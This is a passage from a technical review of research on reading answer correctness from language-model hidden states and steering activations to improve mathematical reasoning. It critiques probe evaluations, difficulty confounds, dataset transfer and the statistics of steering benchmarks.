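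The probe saves computation here but doesn't help the model solve more problems. The rule can only choose among answers the model has already written, and accuracy didn't exceed that of the full runs at any of these thresholds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information. However, the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, and the rest of the model may not be able to use the information it extracts.

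They also found that probes worked much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no training in long reasoning, and suggest that such training strengthens the signal. This may be right, but the probes also had different amounts of training data. The instruct model gave one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model's probe had more than 6,000.

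### The criticisms by Nwadike and colleagues

Nwadike and colleagues object that this work examined only the last layer. By then the model has finished the computation that ranks the possible next tokens. No later layer uses the last layer's output, and neither does attention at later tokens. Adding a vector there can change the next token, and so affect the rest of the text, but it can't change the computation that produced the signal. This is a good reason not to steer with these particular directions, but it doesn't undermine the finding that correctness can be read from hidden states.

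Their next objection concerns unfinished runs. Zhang and colleagues discarded runs longer than 30,000 tokens from the probe data and capped the early-stopping runs at 10,000. When Nwadike and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, 56.7% of the runs passed 10,000 tokens. The early-stopping test used an easier dataset and a different model, so this figure doesn't show that the reported savings are wrong. The 30,000-token limit excluded few MATH problems, leaving 491 of the 500 test problems for the 8B Llama model. The objection matters more for harder problems, because a 10,000-token cap would leave more than half the AIME runs incomplete, and nobody knows how the stopping rule would behave on them.

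They also raise the possibility of contamination, since MATH was public before developers trained these models. A probe might partly detect that the model is reciting a memorised answer. This is less likely on AIME 2025, which took place after DeepSeek released its R1-distilled models, but it provided only 25 to 30 usable problems per model.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues never changed the activations to see what would happen. Early stopping uses the signal to decide when to end a run, so it can't show whether the signal influences the model's reasoning.

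### Predicting success from the question alone

Several groups have found that hidden states carry information about whether a run will be correct before the model has written any of the solution, so this information cannot come only from monitoring the solution's steps.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) computed a pooled contrast from activations recorded at the last token of each question, before the model answered. They did this for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions.

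The direction fitted on TriviaQA predicted correctness on unseen TriviaQA questions with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83. It also transferred to other factual questions, such as which country a city is in, and to bare arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?", where it scored 0.78 to 0.86. On GSM8K it scored only 0.50 to 0.60. Fitting it on more trivia questions didn't help, and choosing the best layer for GSM8K raised the score only to between 0.55 and 0.68. Directions fitted on GSM8K itself did better, so the hidden states contained some signal that the trivia direction didn't capture.

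The researchers suggest that factual recall and mathematical reasoning rely on different internal signals. Their GSM8K test is weak evidence for this because the examples in the prompt gave only answers, without steps. The test therefore measured whether a direction found on trivia questions predicts success at word problems answered without written reasoning. The models solved only 11% to 44% of these problems.

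*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) studied models that wrote out their steps. It trained small neural networks on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three sets of mathematics problems with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Before the first token of the solution, the networks predicted success with 60% to 76% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. BERT, an older text classifier given only the words, reached 54% to 69%, so a fair part of the signal is in the wording of the question.

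Probing later in the solution often did little to improve accuracy. On olympiad problems with Llama, accuracy was 76.4% before the solution began and 75.9% after it ended, though on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it rose from 60% to 69%. The models had a limit of 512 tokens, so a probe could do well partly by detecting problems that need a long solution.

### Difficulty as the thing a probe reads

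All runs on a problem share the same activation at the end of the question, so a question-only probe can't distinguish a successful run from a failed one on the same problem, even if its AUROC is high.

Take the earlier example, in which the model solves an easy problem in 9 of 10 runs and a hard one in 1 of 10. A probe that detects only which problem it is looking at ranks a right run on the easy problem above a wrong run on the hard one. When both runs come from the same problem, it produces a tie. Its AUROC is

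$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90$$

This probe uses no information about the run, yet its score is higher than most of those above. On either problem alone, its AUROC is 0.5.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) found that question-only linear probes predicted the difficulty of competition problems for humans better than the model's own success rate. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty ratings based on secondary-school students' results, where 1 means exactly the same order, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. The gap may be partly noise, because each success rate comes from as few as five runs, while the human ratings are based on large numbers of students. A classifier using only the words of the problem reached correlations of 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty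 and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success.

In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty ratings did. The activations therefore seem to carry some information about which problems are hard for this particular model, beyond how hard people find them.

That information became harder to read as the model reasoned for longer. Between the lowest and highest of GPT-OSS-20B's three reasoning-effort settings, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The AUROC is an average over three datasets, including AIME 2025, where the model missed only two of 30 problems at high effort. A third of the high-effort average therefore depends on how the probe ranked those two failures. The evidence for a decline is stronger on the school competition problems,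 where the correlation with the success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 across nearly 3,000 test problems. A decline makes sense because, when the model reasons for longer, more of the work that determines the outcome happens after the question.

Given these findings, problem difficulty could also explain the results of Zhang and colleagues. They computed their AUROCs over chunks from all problems together, and on MATH the 8B Llama model produced about seven chunks per problem. A probe that detected only difficulty would rank many of those chunks correctly. It might also beat a fixed stopping point, because it would end runs on easy problems at once and let runs on hard ones continue.

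The probes probably detect more than problem difficulty. When the researchers trained probes at different points within a chunk, accuracy rose early, barely changed through the middle and rose again just before the answer, reaching 79%. Difficulty is fixed for a given problem, so it wouldn't explain the late rise. To separate difficulty from correctness, one could compute the AUROC within each problem, comparing only right and wrong answers to the same question, or compare early stopping with a rule that uses a question-only probe.

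### Transfer between datasets

If a probe does well on a dataset it wasn't trained on, it has learned more than the quirks of its training problems. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH, and one trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K. The MATH probe scored 0.63 on the logic puzzles, close to the 0.67 of a probe trained on the puzzles. But for QwQ-32B, the probe trained on MATH scored only 0.55 on GSM8K. Transfer also worsened calibration. On AIME, the transferred Llama probes had calibration errors of 0.25 to 0.31, too large for a stopping threshold chosen on other problems to be reliable.

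*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a run will succeed, so that the system can abandon runs that look hopeless. The paper reports that the probe transfers well between GSM8K and the harder OlympiadBench in both directions, and that it still beats all the baselines after transfer. The paper suggests that the probe captures general properties of the activations rather than surface cues of one dataset. Problem difficulty would be such a property, though, since a problem with many dependent steps is hard in either dataset.

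When probes transfer well to other datasets with one model, that is little reason to expect the same with another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model's answer to a question is correct, not whether a reasoning run is. With Llama, the probes beat a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome by 18.9 percentage points on their own dataset and by 15.2 points on other datasets. With Gemma and Qwen, the transferred probes did worse on average than that baseline.

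A probe trained on a mix of datasets can also score well by detecting which dataset a problem comes from. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examines claims that models represent deduction, induction and abduction differently. Researchers usually take each type of reasoning from a different benchmark, so a probe can separate the types by detecting the benchmark. A correctness probe trained on GSM8K and AIME together could use the same shortcut, since models fail more often on AIME problems. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by training a separate probe for each dataset.

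### Why a readable signal may not change the result

A signal can predict success without affecting it if both have the same cause. In the example of the easy and the hard problem, suppose that some feature $f$ of the activations is 1 on the easy problem and 0 on the hard one. Among runs with $f = 1$, 90% succeed. But if the later layers don't use $f$, setting it to 1 on both problems leaves overall accuracy where it was:

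$$P(\text{right} \mid f = 1) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{right} \mid \text{set } f = 1) = 0.5$$

If the later layers use the feature, changing it will have some effect, but perhaps not a helpful one. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B writes longer solutions to problems that people find harder, even when the model can solve them reliably. Their data can't establish whether an internal estimate of difficulty controls that length, but if it does, steering towards "easy" would make the model reason less on hard problems.

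A signal may also record an outcome that is already settled. At the end of a chunk, the answer is already in the text, so changing the activation that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones doesn't change that answer. Changing the activation could even do harm if the model uses it to decide whether to check its work, because the model could then accept a wrong answer.

In other cases the signal may control confidence. When some models in the trivia study replied "I don't know", their activations lay at the far negative end of the correctness direction. On questions about birth years, Mistral-7B's highest-scoring right answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, while a high-scoring wrong answer put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction may represent confidence. They also cite Ferrando and colleagues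 (2025), who steered a chat model along directions that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Depending on the direction, the model refused to answer or made something up, so steering changed whether it attempted an answer but couldn't supply a missing fact.

A signal could still both predict success and help to cause it. To find one, researchers have to change the activations before the outcome is settled and count how many answers improve. Nwadike and colleagues did this in their small arithmetic model. Correctness was easy to read from the activations, but steering towards it did not reliably produce more right answers.

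## Benchmark trials that add one fixed vector throughout

The simplest way to test a correctness vector is to add it at every token, at the same strength on every problem, and count how many more problems the model solves. Reported gains vary widely. Dutta and colleagues raised scores on grade-school word problems by 14 to 39 percentage points, but they started from a prompt that asked for a direct answer. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) started from models that already wrote out their reasoning, and each model solved only two to nine more of 280 problems with its best vector.

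### The first trial, on small models

In a study presented at ICLR 2025, Højer and colleagues steered Mistral-7B-Instruct and EleutherAI's Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The first task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to", where the right word is "Mary". The second was bAbI, where the model is told that mice fear wolves and that Gertrude is a mouse, and has to name what Gertrude fears. The third was GSM8K. The Pythia models could do only the first task, so all the bAbI and GSM8K results come from Mistral.

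They considered three definitions of failure: requests for a wrong answer, real errors, and random letters. They rejected the first and tested the other two. On the first task, some real errors are questionable, because the grader marks an error if the model completes the sentence with "Carl", though John may well have given the groceries to Carl. Random letters avoid that problem, and they worked better than using the average activation on the task with nothing subtracted.

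The researchers recorded each activation at the last token of an example. On the first two tasks, they joined the question and the correct answer into one string, so the last token was part of the answer and the model had nothing left to work out. They don't mention an exception for questions the model had answered incorrectly. If there was none, the "failed" activations came from the model reading correct answers to those questions, and the contrast was more between two sets of questions than between two ways of reasoning.

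For the first two tasks, the score depended on which answer in a fixed list the model found most probable. The list held every answer in the dataset. Højer and colleagues also measured how steering changed the model's probabilities. Write $P$ for the unsteered probabilities and $P_\alpha$ for those at strength $\alpha$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two differ, and entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability:

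$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{P_\alpha(x)}, \qquad H = -\sum_x P_\alpha(x)\log P_\alpha(x)$$

They expected the divergence to grow in a straight line with the strength, and entropy to fall as probability gathered on the right answer. The divergence instead grew with the square of the strength on the first task for Pythia-2.8B and on bAbI for Mistral. That is what any smooth disturbance does at first. The divergence is zero at $\alpha = 0$ and can't be negative, so its curve is flat there, and for small strengths

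$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}F\alpha^2$$

where $F$ depends on how sensitive the output is to the vector. A random vector would give the same shape with a different $F$, so the shape has no bearing on whether the vector represents reasoning.

As accuracy rose, entropy fell slightly for Pythia-2.8B but rose slightly for Mistral on bAbI. Entropy is a poor guide to accuracy here. If there are two candidates and the probability of the right one rises from 45% to 55%, the model's answer changes from wrong to right but the entropy stays the same. For Pythia-1.4B, entropy fell most sharply at negative strengths, where the researchers think the model was settling on one particular wrong word.

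The average probability of the right answer is more informative than accuracy, and for Pythia-2.8B it barely changed. Accuracy can then rise only if the vector changes answers where the right and wrong names had nearly equal probability. Those changes may have had little to do with understanding the sentence. The researchers built the vector from sentences whose answer is the first name mentioned, but it helped mostly on sentences whose answer is the second. They suggest that it encodes the name's position. Since the best strength also varied between sentence types, a vector that only made the model favor the second name could have produced much of this pattern.

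### The negative strength on GSM8K

On GSM8K, Mistral wrote full solutions, and its accuracy rose at a negative strength. Højer and colleagues describe no step for setting the sign of their principal component, which is otherwise arbitrary, and they note that the better sign differed between models and tasks. The negative strength could therefore be an artifact of the arbitrary sign, or it could mean that moving away from the successful runs helped, which would be hard to reconcile with calling the direction "reasoning". Projecting a few dozen right and wrong runs onto the component would show which explanation is correct.

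They also compared the steered model only with the unsteered one and ran no random-vector control. The missing control matters more than usual because the shift was large. By their description, a strength of 1 adds a vector about as long as the activation, and their worked examples use a strength of −2.6. A random vector of that length might have lowered accuracy, left it unchanged, or raised it too.

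Some improvement is likely whenever a disturbance changes many answers and the researcher picks the best setting afterwards. Højer and colleagues tried strengths from −3 to 3 with Mistral. If they kept the step of 0.1 they used for the Pythia models, they tested 61 settings. Even if accuracy never changed, the highest of 61 independent measurements would on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the true value. Neighbouring strengths produce similar text, so there are fewer independent measurements than settings, but the researchers describe the GSM8K curve as jagged. They also mention training and test problems but no third set for choosing the strength.

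*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tested both signs of a vector on 188 GSM8K solutions that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong. The vector came from factual questions and concerned whether the model treats its own statement as true. The experiment added it around the first wrong token of each solution. Pushing towards disbelief repaired 71 solutions, and pushing the opposite way repaired 33. Every solution was wrong to begin with, so the score could only go up, and the 33 repairs show that disturbing a failed run sometimes rescues it whichever way one pushes. The gap of 38 between the two signs is therefore better evidence that this direction matters than the 71 repairs alone. A similar comparison would strengthen Højer and colleagues' result.

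The bAbI vector and GSM8K's own vector produced nearly equal gains on GSM8K, which fits the same worry, because a general disturbance would produce equal gains. The bAbI vector came from single-word answers with no written steps, so one would expect a vector from worked solutions to have some advantage on worked solutions. The GSM8K vector also helped on bAbI, and Højer and colleagues infer that the vectors capture something common to reasoning tasks.

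Two of the three chosen examples look like better reasoning. One problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two of blue and half that much white. Unsteered, Mistral answered 2.5. With the vector, it wrote the same text until it added that half of two is one bolt of white fibre, then answered 3. On another problem, it counted five hours between one o'clock and five o'clock without the vector and four with it. At a strength of +3, however, it calculated 180 minus 30% as 120 instead of 126, spoiling a solution it had got right without steering. In the robe problem, the vector made the model write down an intermediate value it had skipped, which could be explained by more explicit working as well as by better thinking. Three chosen examples also can't establish how common each kind of change was.

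Højer and colleagues write of "perceived reasoning ability" and decline to define reasoning. In *Improving reasoning in language models via representation engineering*, a short account for general readers, Højer goes a little further. He concludes that reasoning is not a different sort of processing for these models, because a vector can alter performance on reasoning tasks as it can alter the mood of a text. That follows only if the vector altered the reasoning, and a gain in accuracy at an unexplained sign, without a random control, is weak evidence that it did.

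### RealControlBench

Cai and colleagues ran a more orderly trial in October 2026. They divided the 500 problems of MATH-500 into 160 for building vectors, 60 for choosing the layer and strength, and 280 for a single final test. They then used the same settings on 40 problems from AMC 2023 and 30 from AIME 2024. The models were Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it.

They compared several ways of computing the vector from the same pairs of solutions. Besides the difference in means and probe weights, they tried the main axis of variation among all activations (which they call PCA) and the main axis among the paired differences (which they call LAT), which is close to Højer and colleagues' formula. They chose the sign of the PCA vector so that positive strengths point towards the successful solutions. They also tried inference-time intervention (ITI), which shifts only the attention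 heads that best separate the two groups. On Gemma, they tried a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features. Finally, they put the desired behaviour into the prompt instead of using a vector.

Cai and colleagues give percentages. The table converts them into problems solved.

| Method | Qwen: MATH (280) | AMC (40) | AIME (30) | Llama: MATH (280) | AMC (40) | AIME (30) | Gemma: MATH (280) | AMC (40) | AIME (30) |
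|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 228 | 24 | 3 | 136 | 10 | 2 | 141 | 5 | 0 |
| Prompt | 222 | 23 | 6 | 146 | 9 | 2 | 134 | 3 | 0 |
| Difference in means | 235 | 24 | 3 | 129 | 12 | 3 | 141 | 5 | 0 |
| PCA | 235 | 24 | 7 | 137 | 11 | 3 | 143 | 5 | 0 |
| LAT | 232 | 24 | 8 | 139 | 14 | 1 | 139 | 6 | 0 |
| Probe weights | 236 | 24 | 5 | 145 | 11 | 1 | 143 | 5 | 0 |
| ITI | 233 | 23 | 7 | 133 | 12 | 1 | 142 | 6 | 0 |
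| Sparse autoencoder | – | – | – | – | – | – | 139 | 5 | 0 |

Adding the difference-in-means vector raised the number of MATH problems solved by seven on Qwen, lowered it by seven on Llama and left it unchanged on Gemma. The three models together solved 505 of 840 problems both with and without steering, so a test on Qwen alone would have suggested an improvement that the combined results don't show.

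The gain of seven problems is uncertain because Cai and colleagues report only net accuracy, not how many problems changed in each direction. Under an exact McNemar's test, a net change of seven would be significant at the 5% level only if no more than nine of the 280 problems changed outcome. A vector that acts on every token of a long solution may well change more than that. The same calculation applies to the loss on Llama, so the results don't show that the vector harms Llama either.

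Only probe weights and PCA improved all three models. PCA gained seven, one and two problems, and probe weights gained eight, nine and two. The larger gain for probe weights is a little surprising, since a probe can put weight on numbers that help with prediction but are irrelevant to what the model does next. In total, probe weights gained 19 problems out of 840, which would pass the same threshold if fewer than about 94 outcomes changed. But the three models answered the same 280 problems, so their results are not fully independent, and probe weights stand out only after a comparison of five methods. On the competition sets, probe weights gained only one problem on AMC and one on AIME across all three models.

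Qwen's rise on AIME from three problems to eight with LAT is the most striking result in the table, but 30 problems are too few to establish that the gain is real. Even in the best case, where LAT corrected five answers and made none wrong, all five changes would go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time, so the gain can't be significant at the 5% level. Qwen's other results don't show a general improvement at competition mathematics either, because no vector raised its AMC score.

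The baseline score of three may have been unusually low, since prompting doubled it to six and PCA and ITI both raised it to seven. If Qwen had a 20% chance on every AIME problem, it would solve three or fewer in 12% of trials and eight or more in 24%, so the same model could plausibly produce both scores by chance. Real competition problems differ in difficulty, so scores would vary somewhat less than this. Still, one low baseline would make every method compared with it look good, and Hochlehnert and colleagues' results on random seeds show how often a problem set of this size produces one.

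Some of the disappointing results may come from how Cai and colleagues had to choose the layer and strength. With 60 development problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 6.5 points, about twice the largest gain on the 280 test problems. The settings that did best on the 60 development problems may therefore have been far from the best available. A larger development set could reveal better vectors or confirm that there are none.

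Prompting was no more dependable than steering. With the instruction, Qwen solved six fewer problems and Gemma seven fewer, but Llama solved ten more, compared with nine more for the best vector. So the vectors helped on Qwen and Gemma, where this particular instruction did not. None of the comparisons used a random vector, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain any disturbance would have produced.

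### What the RealControlBench vectors contain

Cai and colleagues took the successful solutions in this trial from GPT-5.1, a much stronger model than the one tested, and kept only those with a correct final answer. They paired each with the tested model's own solution to the same problem, whether right or wrong. Following DenseSteer, an earlier method for steering mathematical reasoning, they took the difference between the two. They state that the contrast is between a teacher's reasoning and the model's own.

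A short calculation gives an idea of how little correctness such a vector may hold. Let $a$ be the average shift between the model's own correct solutions and GPT-5.1's, let $c$ be the average shift from a wrong solution to a right one, and let $p$ be the share of the model's own solutions that were right. If the two shifts add, then

$$v = a + (1-p)\,c$$

When the model had solved the problem, the pair adds only the difference in authorship to the vector. Qwen solved 81% of the test problems. If it did about as well on the 160 problems used to build the vector, then around 130 of its 160 "failures" were correct solutions, and the vector includes the correctness shift at only 0.19 of its full size. For Llama and Gemma, which solved about half, that fraction is close to 0.5.

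The difference in means worked best on Qwen, where the vector contains the least information about correctness. If correctness caused the effect, we would expect the vector to work best on Llama and Gemma. The results therefore don't support the idea that these vectors work by moving a model from wrong reasoning to right. They don't rule it out either, because the authorship shift also differs between models, and probe weights did as well on Llama as on Qwen.

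Authorship involves several differences that could affect a score. GPT-5.1 may write longer or shorter solutions and lay them out differently. Its solutions had to pass a check of the final answer, so presumably nearly all of them ended in a form that the grader could read. The model's own solutions did not have to pass this check. Because the final test grades the boxed answer, a vector that made a model box its answer more reliably would raise the score without helping it solve more problems. The tested model also reads GPT-5.1's text instead of writing it, and the wording will often be less predictable to it than its own. That difference also enters the average.

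The same benchmark includes a trial on reasoning length, in which both solutions in every pair were correct but one was more concise. A difference-in-means vector from 64 such pairs shortened Qwen's reasoning by 3% and raised its score on all 500 MATH problems from 403 to 409. On Llama it shortened the reasoning by 19% and cut the score from 253 to 153. Asking Llama in the prompt to be brief shortened the reasoning by 30% and lowered the score by only 17 problems. So a vector that contains no contrast between right and wrong can lower accuracy by far more than any vector in the table above raised it. A change of a few problems in either direction could therefore easily come from style.

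A fixed vector can also seem harmless on easy problems but lower scores substantially on hard ones. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered Qwen3 models away from checking their own work. The smallest model lost 0.8 points on GSM8K, but models of every size lost 3 to 7 points on competition problems.

### A large gain over a prompt for direct answers

Dutta and colleagues built their vectors by contrasting the model's own right and wrong answers, and they ran the random-vector controls that the other two trials lack. The vectors raised accuracy on 1,319 GSM8K problems by more than chance can explain, from 66.8% to 83.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76.2% to 89.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 49.4% to 88.0% for Gemma4-12B.

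The starting scores were low because the prompt asked for the answer directly. With a step-by-step prompt and no vector, the same models scored 83.4%, 92.3% and 96.1%. Only Llama did better with the vector than with the step-by-step prompt, and the difference was 0.3 points, or about four problems. On MATH-500, Llama went from 42.4% to 45.2% with the vector and reached 47.0% with the step-by-step prompt.

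In one of their examples, Mary has 30 sheep, half of which give one kilogram of milk a day and half two. Asked for a direct answer, Llama gave a total of 15 kilograms. With the vector added, it began with "To find the total milk collected", calculated 15 and 30 kilograms for the two halves, and added them to get 45. The step-by-step prompt led to the same answer but took 323 tokens, three times as many as the steered solution. The vector therefore made the model work through the problem briefly, which saves money when tokens are billed, but it doesn't make the model reason better than it does with a step-by-step prompt.

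This outcome is unsurprising given how Dutta and colleagues built the vectors. In the runs they used, right answers tended to begin with "To", the start of a derivation, and wrong ones with a dollar sign. Llama's unsteered replies on GSM8K averaged 93 tokens, many more than a bare number takes, so it must often have shown some working despite the instruction. If those runs succeeded more often, the average over right answers would include a tendency to show working, and the average over wrong answers a tendency to state a number at once. Dutta and colleagues then chose the attention heads that most promote the words right answers begin with, such as "To". Both the averaging and the choice of heads favour a vector that encourages the model to show its working.

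Their controls confirm that the effect depends on the particular heads and direction. On MATH-500, steering eight random heads from the same layer left Llama's accuracy at 41.1%, almost the same as without steering. Using ITI, which chooses the heads where correctness is easiest to read, lowered it to 23.6%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 30.6%. This is the clearest example so far that steering with an easily read signal can reduce accuracy.

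A single head raised the GSM8K score by 10.0 points, compared with 18.7 for all eight together. This fits better with the model switching between two ways of responding than with its arithmetic becoming more reliable at every step, though it doesn't rule out the latter.

The vectors also worked on problems from other sources. With the settings from GSM8K, Llama rose from 60.4% to 71.1% on GSM-Plus, which contains GSM8K problems altered to cause mistakes, and Qwen3-4B rose from 65.6% to 80.4%. With the settings from MATH, Qwen3-4B rose from 35.4% to 49.1% on HARP, a set of harder competition problems. Llama wrote twice as much on HARP and gained only 1.2 points. Dutta and colleagues take the transfer as a sign that the vector captures a property of the model rather than of one dataset. That seems right, but the property could be a readiness to show working, which helps on nearly any mathematics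 problem.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes a very similar effect with a vector that was not built from right and wrong runs. The vector, a difference in means, brought Gemma-2-9B to 58.7% on GSM8K by making it consistently produce the word "First". Prompting with that word gave nearly the same score, and a prompt with eight worked examples scored clearly higher than both. The last-layer vector in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* had a similar effect, favouring "To" and "Step". Three different procedures have produced vectors that act largely through the opening of the answer.

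One could test whether Dutta and colleagues' vectors do more than a step-by-step prompt by adding them to a model that already has one. If Qwen3-4B then scored well above 92.3% on GSM8K, the vector would be adding something that the prompt does not. RealControlBench is the nearest available comparison, since its models write out their reasoning even without steering. Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in both trials, solves a little under half the MATH problems when it shows its working. In RealControlBench, its best vector gained 3.2 points. The comparison is loose because the vectors came from different contrasts, but it suggests that most of the large gains disappear once the model is already showing its work.

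The cleanest contrast is between a right and a wrong run by the same model on the same problem, and neither trial uses it. Dutta and colleagues have the right labels but pool different problems, while Cai and colleagues pair solutions by problem but take the two from different authors. Cai and colleagues could fix this fairly easily by sampling each model several times on the 160 problems and keeping the problems it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Many problems would probably qualify for Llama and Gemma, whose success rates are near one half.

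### Factual and medical questions

Evidence from outside mathematics is also divided. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fits a correctness direction on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tests it on 617 others. It compares this direction with a random one and with one orthogonal to it. Steering with the random direction changed accuracy by 0.8 points and steering with the orthogonal one changed it by 0.3, neither distinguishable from zero. Only the fitted direction had a significant effect on the first model tested.

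The controls are good, but the paper measures the effect as the difference in score between a strong negative push and a strong positive one. If the negative push lowered the score by ten points and the positive push did nothing, the effect would still be ten points, even though steering had not improved the model. The grader also counts an answer as correct when it shares more words with the listed right answers than with the listed wrong ones, so a vector could change the score by changing the model's vocabulary. The test uses short answers to factual questions, so even a real gain would be weak evidence about long chains of reasoning.

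*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a negative result on medical questions. A probe predicted correctness from the activations with an AUROC of 0.72, but steering along a single direction taken from the probe lowered accuracy on 1,273 questions by 4.6 points (uncertainty interval 1.9 to 7.4). More specific vectors changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.8 points, and all their intervals included zero. In a separate test on 300 questions, a fixed contrastive vector significantly lowered accuracy (McNemar's test, p = 0.018).

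On the same 300 questions, steering changed many answers but had little net effect on accuracy. One version added the vector only when the probe judged that the answer was probably going wrong. It corrected 45 answers and spoiled 37, for a net gain of eight, or 2.7 points. If corrections and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a third of the time. Another version corrected 38 and spoiled 37. These versions were close to constant steering, because the probe gave the answer less than a 50% chance of being correct at more than 93% of the intermediate tokens. A stricter threshold reduced the share of steered tokens to 61%, and accuracy still hardly changed.

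## Trials that intervene only at chosen steps or neurons

A vector added at every token affects successful runs as well as failing ones, and each right answer it makes wrong cancels out a wrong answer it corrects. Three studies from 2026 try to avoid this by steering more selectively. One steers a run only when it strays from the usual path of successful runs. Another uses a different vector for each phase of the solution. The third changes 50 neurons and doesn't intervene on problems the model will probably solve anyway. The main gains they report range from 5 to 14 percentage points, on models that already write out their steps.

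A model that fails a problem once may solve it on the next attempt, so any intervention that makes it write a different solution will fix some failures by chance. This could explain some of the gains.

### What a second attempt repairs by chance

Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems in 60% of its runs. On the first attempt it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If it tries all 100 again without any steering, about 24 of the 40 failures become successes and about 24 of the 60 successes become failures. The repair rate is 60%, but accuracy hasn't changed. In general, if the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$,

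$$\mathbb{E}[\text{repaired}] = \sum_i (1-p_i)\,p_i = \mathbb{E}[\text{spoiled}]$$

A high repair rate is therefore no evidence of better reasoning unless fewer answers are spoiled than repaired.

All three methods keep the text already written and change only what comes next. If the trigger depends only on the text so far, a fresh continuation is on average no more likely to succeed than the one it replaces, so resampling still repairs about as many runs as it spoils. Accuracy would rise if someone instead noticed that a run had gone wrong, discarded it and started again.

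This argument holds only if the unsteered run is typical, which it may not be under greedy decoding. The model can then get stuck in a loop that it would escape when sampling, and almost any disturbance helps. Gains can also appear by chance when researchers look only at some groups of problems. None of the three studies ran the best control, which would let the unsteered model continue with new random choices wherever the same trigger fires.

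### Correcting runs that leave the average path

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, with a prompt that makes the model begin each step with "Step" and a number. The researchers recorded the last layer's activation just before each of these markers. Between the first and second steps, activations moved almost equally far in correct runs (170.1 units) and incorrect runs (169.8). Between the last step and the answer, they moved further in correct runs (115.0) than in incorrect ones (101.6).

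A probe on late-step activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.63 for early steps. Length explains little of the late-step score, since the number of steps alone gave 0.65 and balancing the lengths of right and wrong runs barely lowered the score. Layout may explain more, because the same probe scored only 0.60 on GSM8K solutions that the model wrote without a prescribed format.

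To steer, the researchers first found the 128 directions along which the activations of right training runs vary most. They described each activation by its coordinates $z$ along those directions and averaged them over right runs, separately for each step. The averages $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$ form what the paper calls the ideal trajectory. On a new problem, they measured how far the run was from this path at step $j$, and how far it had strayed in total:

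$$\delta_j = \lVert z_j - \mu_j \rVert, \qquad D_j = \sum_{i \le j} \delta_i$$

If either number passed a threshold for that step, they moved the activation towards $\mu_j$ along the first 32 directions $u_k$:

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{32} (\mu_{j,k} - z_{j,k})\,u_k$$

Suppose the average at some step is (4, 1), the threshold for $\delta$ is 2, and a run is at (1, 1). The distance is 3, so the correction is applied, and at a strength of 0.5 it moves the run to (2.5, 1). A run that is off by 1.5 at every step never passes this threshold, but its total deviation reaches 6 after four steps and may pass the threshold on total deviation. The trigger doesn't use the answer to the test problem, though the path comes from correct training runs and the researchers tuned the thresholds on separate data.

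On six-step problems, accuracy rose from 75.44% to 83.04%, which fits a rise from 129 to 142 correct answers out of 171. On seven-step problems, it rose from 67.69% to 75.38%, which fits a rise from 44 to 49 out of 65. At least 97% of the originally correct answers stayed correct, so steering spoiled at most three answers in the first group and one in the second. The six-step result is hard to attribute to chance, because even if steering corrected 16 answers and spoiled three, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if corrections and losses were equally likely. The seven-step result is too small to be convincing alone.

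Problems with five or fewer steps showed almost no change. If nothing else changed, the method solved 18 more of the 1,319 test problems, raising overall accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

Grouping problems by the length of the unsteered run can also create a gain. Suppose the model usually solves a problem in four steps but this time took seven and got it wrong. A new attempt would probably be shorter and more often right, so the seven-step group would improve even if the vector did nothing useful. For this to explain the whole gain, other groups would have to lose as many correct answers. A loss of 18 among the roughly 930 problems with three to five steps would be 1.9 points, which doesn't fit well with "near-zero changes". This effect is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but it could have enlarged the gain in the longest groups.

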